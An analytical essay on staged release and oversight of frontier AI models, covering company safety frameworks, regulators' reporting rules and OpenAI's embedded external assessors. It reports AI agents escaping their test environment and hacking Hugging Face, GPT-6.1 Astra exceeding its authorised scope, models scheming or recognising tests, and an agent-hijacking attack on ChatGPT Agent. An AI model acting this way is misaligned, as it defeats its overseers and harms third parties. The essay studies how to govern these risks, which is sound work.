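OpenAI says who decides and how large a harm counts as severe, but it doesn't give a figure for the acceptable likelihood of that harm. Its framework tells staff to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard case by case, so an outsider can't learn from it what any particular release had to achieve.

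OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists releasing a model to successively wider groups as a safeguard, because trusted users are less likely to cause severe harm. It also lists the same practice, with careful monitoring for abuse, as a way to test whether safeguards based on trust are working. A stage can serve both purposes, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much abuse in one group should stop it from admitting the next. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one, but argues more broadly that it isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI says too little about how sure it must be that safeguards work.

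OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. It also contains something close to a withdrawal criterion. Before a release, OpenAI records why the remaining risk is acceptable and names foreseeable conditions that could undermine that reasoning. For example, the reasoning might depend on nobody having found a reliable way around the model's refusals. Publishing these conditions before a stage begins would let outsiders see when OpenAI ought to reconsider.

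Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not define that standard, which is its strictest. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) states that the company could not rule out such ability in Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some of the development work and was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and began releasing it. OpenAI applied the threshold cautiously by treating ability it could not rule out as a positive result, but nobody could have used the 2025 text to predict what Astra would need before release.

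OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Anthropic relies more on written arguments. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its released models and some internal ones, and explains whether it thinks their benefits justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must then approve the report. A major part of the case for going ahead is sometimes marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger already posed by other companies' models.

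Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which protections will be enough. But it promises to delay development and release if it has a significant lead over its competitors with a "highly capable" model and can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress is going about twice as fast, plausibly because of automation. In situations its commitments don't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

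*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic can report an unacceptably high level of risk across the industry and still proceed. Risk Reports are also of limited use in a staged release because a two-week stage could begin and end between two of them, although Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

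Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the decision to release a model also depends on argument. Before Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, it reviews a safety case, a detailed explanation of how it has reduced the risks.

These frameworks reasonably omit a failure-count rule, because no company can wait for four disasters that each kill thousands of people and then calculate an upper bound. It has to reason from tests, near misses and what attackers would need. But a limited release stage also produces failures that staff can count, such as deleted records, leaked data and wrongly blocked requests. The OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks set no limits on these failures. Anthropic's reason for avoiding specifics is that nobody yet knows which evaluations will matter, but that reason is much weaker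 here.

### Two decisions against access

#### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable is designed for the public, while Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted. On 12 June 2026, days after their release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access on national security grounds. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

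Two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to some "trusted" US organisations, while Fable stayed offline. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted vetted users more than Anthropic's safeguards. At that point the government was also moving towards allowing Fable's return, and on 1 September Anthropic released an updated version, Fable 5.1.

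Many security experts thought the order was a mistake. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, said almost nobody in the industry believed the order had any factual basis, the Associated Press reported. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also had. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks also thought there was some truth in the warning.

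Stamos's argument was about marginal risk. If he was right, attackers could have used another model and the suspension mostly hurt legitimate users, but Fable could still have been unsafe. Amazon, as Anthropic's main cloud backer, had an interest in the outcome. Outsiders also had grounds to suspect the government of a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war.

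A stated test would have helped both sides. For example, the government could have required that independent attackers get forbidden hacking help from Fable in fewer than 1% of attempts. Anthropic would have known what to fix, and outsiders could have judged whether the order was fair. But the government hadn't yet finished its framework for examining new models.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. An agent with this fault, if asked to test one company's server, might also attack another's. In November, OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

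This is fairly good evidence that a company can stop a valuable product on its own judgement. Earlier that month, OpenAI had promised to slow or stop the deployment of systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and it then did so. But it was under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and a company without that scrutiny might have decided differently.

"Reliably" could mean 99% of the time or 99.999%. An agent that runs a million tasks a day would exceed its authority 10,000 times a day at 99%, and ten times a day at 99.999%. With a published figure, customers could have known how reliably GPT-6.1 Astra had to stay within its authority before they got access to it.

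Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra also did less damage than withdrawing Fable. Nobody outside OpenAI had built a product on Astra because it wasn't public, whereas Fable's users lost a service they had started to use. Developers should therefore apply their strictest criteria before they widen access. Once thousands of businesses depend on a model, the people deciding whether to withdraw it will know that even a justified withdrawal will harm some of them.

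### Separate permits for each stage

In California, state regulators decide when makers of driverless cars may move to the next stage. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver in the car, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission separately decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. Companies that are testing must report collisions within ten days and file annual reports of disengagements, the occasions when the automated system handed over control or the safety driver took it.

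Regulators used these powers several times in 2023 with Cruise, a driverless taxi company. In August, the commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

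The DMV could therefore send Cruise back to an earlier stage without ending its work. Because the stages were legally separate, Cruise couldn't move forward again just because its managers felt ready. An AI developer could also send a hosted model back a stage by returning it to its vetted users, much as the US government did when it let Mythos 5 back.

The DMV still had to use judgement. It acted after one serious collision and a dispute about what Cruise had disclosed, without waiting for Cruise's average crash rate to cross a threshold. It also had to rely partly on information from the company, some of which is a poor basis for a threshold. A company can have fewer disengagements by testing on quiet, straight roads, just as an AI developer can have fewer failures by giving access to careful organisations with simple tasks.

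Permits would be harder to apply to AI models than to driverless cars. A regulator can limit driverless cars to one city and a few hundred vehicles, but a chatbot can become available in every city on the same day. Developers also change their models so often that requiring a permit for each version could delay urgent fixes. To avoid such delays, a regulator could require permits only for large changes, such as opening a powerful hacking model to the public, and always allow developers to make safeguards stricter.

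According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models, and regulators to have the power to block releases whose risks are unacceptable. This would move the decision outside the company, but someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold is hard to argue with on the day of a launch. If the limit is four failures and there have been five, the system is over the limit, even if the head of product points out that a competitor is releasing next week. Customers and regulators can also check whether the developer kept to the rule.

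But developers can meet a threshold without making the system safer, especially if the measure is poor. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders want the industry to agree on levels of ability that a company may exceed only after showing that it has adequate safeguards. They propose basing the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the limit depended on perplexity alone, a company just below it could make its model much more capable through better reasoning without crossing it. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

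Thresholds also miss problems nobody thought to measure, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. A developer that decided by thresholds alone would ignore expert testers who felt that something was wrong.

People using their judgement can respond to such warnings, but they can also give in to commercial pressure. Those who decide at OpenAI and Anthropic are also responsible for their companies' success. In April 2025, The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness said automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That may be true, since automated tests are faster, but outsiders can't easily tell a more efficient review from a weaker one.

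Both companies also allow competitors' behaviour to affect their standards. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. These limits are useful, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

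Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That argument has some force against stopping frontier model development for a year, but much less against limiting a model to 20 organisations for another month, which a developer can do without giving up its research or falling far behind.

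*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post from October 2026, describes an exchange about how far to trust Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, gave the loss of its unilateral commitments to slow or stop as one reason for doubt. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made, including the delay of Mythos. Anthropic later postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Amodei considers this substantial when only a few months separate the leading US companies. These decisions show that the company's judgement can resist commercial pressure, but the public hears mostly about the occasions when a company stopped, and much less about borderline cases where it went ahead.

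A company can also loosen a fixed rule after breaking it. Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished tests three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months. It said the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. Its reasoning was probably right, and it disclosed the lapse itself. But a limit provides little protection if a developer can relax it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Changes to expansion criteria should therefore apply only from the next stage.

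Anthropic has also replaced a difficult judgement with a simpler rule. In February 2026, it said that showing a model had not reached one of its danger thresholds for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it didn't rely on those assessments alone. Staff still have to judge whether a model is "clearly" more capable, but that is easier than proving that it falls short of a threshold it may be close to.

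The best arrangement gives the decider more discretion to stop a release than to approve one. If the model fails a threshold, the decider can't widen access. Any exception should need the board's approval and a published explanation before access widens. If the model passes, the decider may widen access or hold it, for example because experienced testers are uneasy. Anthropic already does part of this by requiring extra approval for decisions that rest on marginal risk.

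The four-failure rule will delay some safe systems, since it holds back a model with half the permitted failure rate more than half the time. The extra weeks are justified for an agent that can break into a hospital's computers. For a homework chatbot whose serious failures are easy to reverse, a developer could reasonably use an 80% bound, under which six failures would pass.

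## Reporting to regulators and letting outsiders check

Most of what the public knows about how released models behave comes from the companies that released them. Some laws now require developers to keep monitoring a system after release and to report serious incidents to a regulator. The table covers the main EU and US laws.

| Rules | Who they cover | Main duties after release | Incident reports | In force |
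|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants | Follow a monitoring plan for the system's whole life | To national regulators: 2 days for widespread breaches or disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
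| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, keep track of serious incidents | To the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of those models that choose to sign | Monitor released models, give outside evaluators access, update risk reports | To the AI Office: 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Since August 2025, but voluntary |
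| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million a year (some duties also cover smaller firms) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | To the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers as in California | Publish a safety framework and follow it | To the state within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

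The EU's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that summer, so the most detailed monitoring duties in the table are not yet in force.

### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

Under Article 72, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about serious incidents. If three insurers had the same problem after a model update, rules like these would make it more likely that someone connected the cases.

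Under Article 73, an event is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could hide the cause. For a hosted model, the simplest way to follow this rule is to save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before rolling back.

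California's definition is much narrower. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

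If an agent deletes a hospital's records and nobody gets hurt, the developer probably doesn't have to report it in California. The same is true of most failures that should decide whether a developer widens a release, such as data leaks. The July attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside the definition of a reportable incident, since there are no reports that it injured anyone, though it could still have qualified under the clause on deception.

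The California law also has a gap that affects staged release. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but giving a model to outsiders mainly to evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company could argue that a preview with 20 organisations is an evaluation and publish nothing until general release. That argument would be weaker if the organisations were paying customers using the model for ordinary work.

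All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or determines that one has happened, not when it occurs. Suppose two developers each have a serious incident on 1 March under a 15-day rule. One has good monitoring, notices the same day and must report by 16 March. The other notices on 1 May and has until 16 May. Both can comply, even though the regulator hears about the second incident two months later. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking every report to include the date the incident occurred and the date the company learned of it, which would show how long detection took.

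The penalties differ greatly too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company that breaches its rules on general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million.

### How OpenAI puts the duties into practice

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and EU rules. The legal entity responsible for compliance is OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU.

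For each model the rules cover, OpenAI writes a report on the risks it assessed and how it reduced them. For models under the EU Act, it promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting those risks has been materially undermined. OpenAI's examples of what could trigger an update are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that make it riskier, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it updates a model, to see whether the model needs a fuller assessment.

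OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last one, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code. These exceptions avoid needless paperwork, but the first is too broad for a staged release. A model can stay the same while its users grow from 20 vetted organisations to several hundred million people, which changes the risk. OpenAI would have to rely on its trigger for riskier uses to detect this.

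Six months is also a long time at the current pace of releases. OpenAI started releasing Astra ten weeks after the GPT-5.6 preview began, so GPT-5.6 stopped being its most capable model before a six-month check was due. The triggers therefore matter more than the schedule, but they work only if monitoring detects the change.

OpenAI handles incidents in roughly this order:

1. Someone or something raises a possible incident. It might be an automated monitor, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or a journalist.
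2. Staff decide whether it is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the right teams.
3. A response team contains the problem and works out its cause, scope and impact.
4. OpenAI fixes the underlying cause and may write a retrospective.
5. Staff check whether any law requires a report and, if so, send one by the deadline.

This process is sensible, particularly because it doesn't rely on automated monitors alone, but the published version sets no internal time limits. If the legal check waited until staff had finished investigating, a two-day or 72-hour deadline could pass, so a developer should start that check as soon as it has rated the severity.

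OpenAI's framework covers the use of models to run influence operations or interfere in elections. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may be a better defence against such manipulation than testing beforehand. That seems right, because a manipulative campaign needs an audience. But OpenAI calls this category exploratory and hasn't defined risk tiers for it, as it has for hacking, weapons and loss of control. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much manipulation its monitors would have to find before it restricted a model.

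The company promises to review the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. But it says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts.

The first alert in July's Hugging Face incident apparently came from outside OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. It adds that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

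The complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the new frontier law. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. No court has tested these allegations yet. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab had found. If the state's account is right, a regulator that depends on a company's own reports also needs the power to demand records.

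### What medical devices can teach

Medical device makers have had similar duties for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a device based on evidence from a limited number of patients, much as an AI developer widens access based on evidence from a limited release. The FDA can require more evidence after the device is on sale.

The FDA can require a study as a condition of approving a medical device. Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can also order a study later for certain devices, including those that stay in the body for more than a year and those whose failure would probably cause serious harm. The manufacturer must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin the study within 15 months. The FDA publishes a list of these studies and their progress, so outsiders can see that some are late and which ones they are.

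Manufacturers must normally report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or within five working days if urgent action is needed. Hospitals must also report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. Many of these reports go into a public database, where doctors can check whether others have had the same problem. As with AI incident databases, nobody can use it to calculate a failure rate.

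Software that changes after approval was a harder problem, because a company might need new permission for each significant update. In 2022, Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the company describes the changes it wants to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans, and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from the new machine and release the update without asking again, provided that the update finds at least 95% of strokes in a set of 1,000 scans that weren't used to train it and does no worse on scans from the old machines. If the company decides to look for tumours too, it needs a new review.

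#### What carries over to general-purpose models

The power to order a study would transfer well to AI regulation. A regulator could give a developer a year to find out whether regular users of a chatbot become more dependent on it, and could specify the comparison group. None of the laws in the table specifies studies like this. They let developers choose the questions, and developers have little reason to choose ones whose answers might embarrass them.

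Advance approval of changes would suit some parts of a staged release. Someone outside the company could approve the developer's expansion criteria beforehand. For example, the developer could be allowed to loosen a hacking filter for hospitals if the filter wrongly blocks more than 5% of their requests and outside testers still can't get forbidden help. Similar criteria could cover raising a usage cap or admitting a new kind of customer.

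This approach would work much less well for retraining a general-purpose model. The stroke software has one task, and hospitals can eventually find out which patients had strokes. A chatbot is used for thousands of tasks, many without a correct answer, and retraining can change behaviour that nobody thought to test, as OpenAI found with the goblins. A regulator could approve the changes a developer planned, but not the ones the developer didn't foresee.

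Medical device rules can apply to a product built on a general-purpose model when its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The maker can define the product's purpose and measure whether it works. But the product's approved plan would also have to cover updates to the underlying model, which another company controls. The maker could manage this by keeping a fixed version of the model until the new one has passed the tests.

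### What outsiders can verify

#### Incident reports

Incident reports give regulators the information developers choose to share, but the public sees little of it. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary with the companies' identities removed. Confidentiality encourages frank reports and keeps attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses. But it also prevents a hospital choosing between two models from finding out which developer has reported more incidents.

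California's law also protects certain employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities. This helps because staff may know about an incident their company has decided not to report.

#### Researcher access

Outside researchers can test a released model through the same service as everyone else, but they can't see what other users do with it, and the developer may ban them for trying to break the safeguards. The EU Code deals with some of this by having signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards where these exist. The promise doesn't cover models that count as similarly safe or safer.

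Governments have already found faults in released products this way. In July 2025, testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could control a computer and use websites for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), the testers had early access and kept testing after the release. At first they thought attackers couldn't exploit the weaknesses, but they then combined the weaknesses with a trick that hijacks the agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in.

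A team that stopped at its first conclusion would have reported two harmless bugs, which is a good reason to give outsiders more than a few days and to let them continue working after launch.

#### Audits

An audit goes further than a test of the model because the auditor checks the company's records against its claims. California requires developers to publish their frameworks but not to hire an outsider to check that they follow them. Illinois has passed a law on audits of frontier developers that addresses this weakness.

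For a staged release, an auditor could check how staff counted failures. Suppose a developer reports four serious failures and 5,000 minor ones, and the auditor re-reads a random 300 of the minor cases. If none turned out to be serious, the auditor could estimate, using the rule of three, that staff had misclassified less than about 1% of the minor cases. That could still be up to 50 serious failures, far more than the four reported, so the auditor would need to read most of the minor cases. The auditor would also have to sample sessions that nobody had flagged.

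### Assessors inside OpenAI

Developers have let outsiders test unreleased models for years. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model isn't enough. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, shares METR's concern about dangers during internal use. It also argues that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo therefore proposes putting evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

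In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic had promised something similar. Ten days later, OpenAI published the four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so. One principle is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but if a release stage lasts two weeks and the company has a month to respond, the public will read the findings after access has widened.

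On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for redactions and approves which staff Apollo may freely interview |
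| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and of what the monitors caught | Covers one training run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
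| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls.

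The publication terms are better than giving OpenAI a simple veto. The newsletter thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions as essential to the deal.

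Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish a list of what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI declined. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have power over the company.

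#### Whether this meets the September pledge

Transluce says its access to OpenAI isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow remits. She said that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before any substantial conversation. An employee who wants to report that a manager ignored a warning probably won't do so under that rule.

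Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. They may have a grievance, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and knew what outsiders had been able to see.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce says that OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is a reasonable precaution before giving outsiders access to unreleased models. It is less clear why security requires OpenAI to know which of its own employees raise concerns.

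Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Goodfire looks the least independent of the four assessors, since its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined.

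The new agreements still give assessors far more time than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had. Apollo's team of six will have four months, whereas the three investigators, according to Mother Jones, spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

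But OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on how it monitors a model after release. That is a reasonable place to start because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, but none of the four is due to check how often customers misuse a released model, how many honest requests the filters block, or whether OpenAI had good grounds for widening access. thezvi points out that none is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments either.

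The focus on internal use also fits badly with Transluce's terms. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but the public will get results only for released models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception only in the internal model, nobody outside the company except the board's safety committee will read about it.

The second Transluce assessment could be more relevant to staged release. OpenAI and Transluce haven't settled the details, but they intend to run it for about eight weeks in early 2027 and give Transluce access to information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. To judge those decisions properly, Transluce would need to see the criteria OpenAI set before each stage, the results it had when it widened access, and any objections its staff raised.

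## Keeping monitoring going, and why it often lapses

Regulators and auditors can check a released system's record only if someone is still collecting evidence months after launch. This monitoring can fail in several ways, and an outsider can often tell how it failed.

| What went wrong | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|
| Nobody set up monitoring | No baseline, budget or list of measures from before the launch |
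| Monitoring stopped | The latest result gets older while people keep using the system |
| Monitoring continued, but nobody acted on it | Reports arrive on time, but decisions about access never mention them, even after a bad result |

Stopping is sometimes reasonable. Rao and colleagues list as an open question whether to stop re-evaluating a model once its developer has withdrawn it or released a more powerful one. Withdrawal is usually a good reason to stop, but a newer release is a poor one if people still use the old model, even though it is easy to act on. For example, OpenAI's six-monthly check covers only its most capable models, so an older model with millions of users can lose coverage.

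### How many hospitals monitor their AI

Some of the best figures come from American hospitals. ASTP/ONC, the US health department's technology office, analysed a yearly survey and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in 2024. These models estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. The table covers the hospitals that used them.

| What the hospital checked | All or most models | Some or few models | Didn't know |
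|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2023 | 63% | 17% | – |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias, 2023 | 44% | 29% | – |
| Bias, 2024 | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction, 2024 | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The office's headline figure is that 79% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored models after introducing them (the table's 58% and 20% add up to slightly less because of rounding). The 58% is a better guide to how many hospitals monitor thoroughly, because a hospital with 20 models counts towards the 79% even if it monitors only two of them.

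About 3% of hospitals said they did no monitoring at all, and six times as many didn't know. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. A clinical department might be monitoring its models well without telling that person, but then the results aren't reaching someone who should see them.

Press reports of an earlier study in *Health Affairs* gave lower figures. MedTech Dive reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them locally in 2023, and *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reported that fewer than half had checked for bias. Both studies used the same survey. The lower figures are close to the table's 63% and 44%, so they probably count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

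Hospitals reported all these figures themselves, and about half of hospitals didn't answer the 2024 survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that nonrespondents were more often small, rural and outside any hospital group. Both analyses gave extra weight to similar hospitals that did respond. This weighting can't correct for any hospital that didn't respond because it had no staff to spare, and such a hospital probably had nobody to monitor its models either. The true shares may therefore be lower.

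The survey did not cover monitoring after introduction until 2024, so it can't yet show whether hospitals without monitoring gave it up or never started.

### How many public projects have a good evaluation plan

The UK has a longer record for its biggest public projects, which include railways, hospitals, defence and IT programmes. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in *Evaluating government spending* (2021) that only 8% of spending on these projects had robust evaluation plans in 2019. The Evaluation Task Force, a government unit set up in 2021, has since reviewed the projects again, and Moore (2025), who works there, gives the results.

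| Year | Projects | Share of projects with robust plans | Share of spending with robust plans | Spending without robust plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 108 | 8% | 8% | £397 billion |
| 2023 | 244 | 22% | 41% | £473 billion |
| 2024 | 227 | 30% | 44% | £470 billion |
| 2025 | 227 | 34% | 45% | £456 billion |

The shares have clearly improved. But the total cost of the projects nearly doubled, so more spending lacked a robust plan in 2025 than in 2019, at least before adjusting for inflation. Most of the improvement by value had happened by 2023.

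The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation of Major Government Projects* (2025) reports that 63% of projects had some form of evaluation plan and 34% had a high-quality one, which leaves 29% with a weaker plan.

These figures count plans, not completed evaluations, so a department that writes an excellent plan and abandons it two years later still counts as a success until someone reviews it again.

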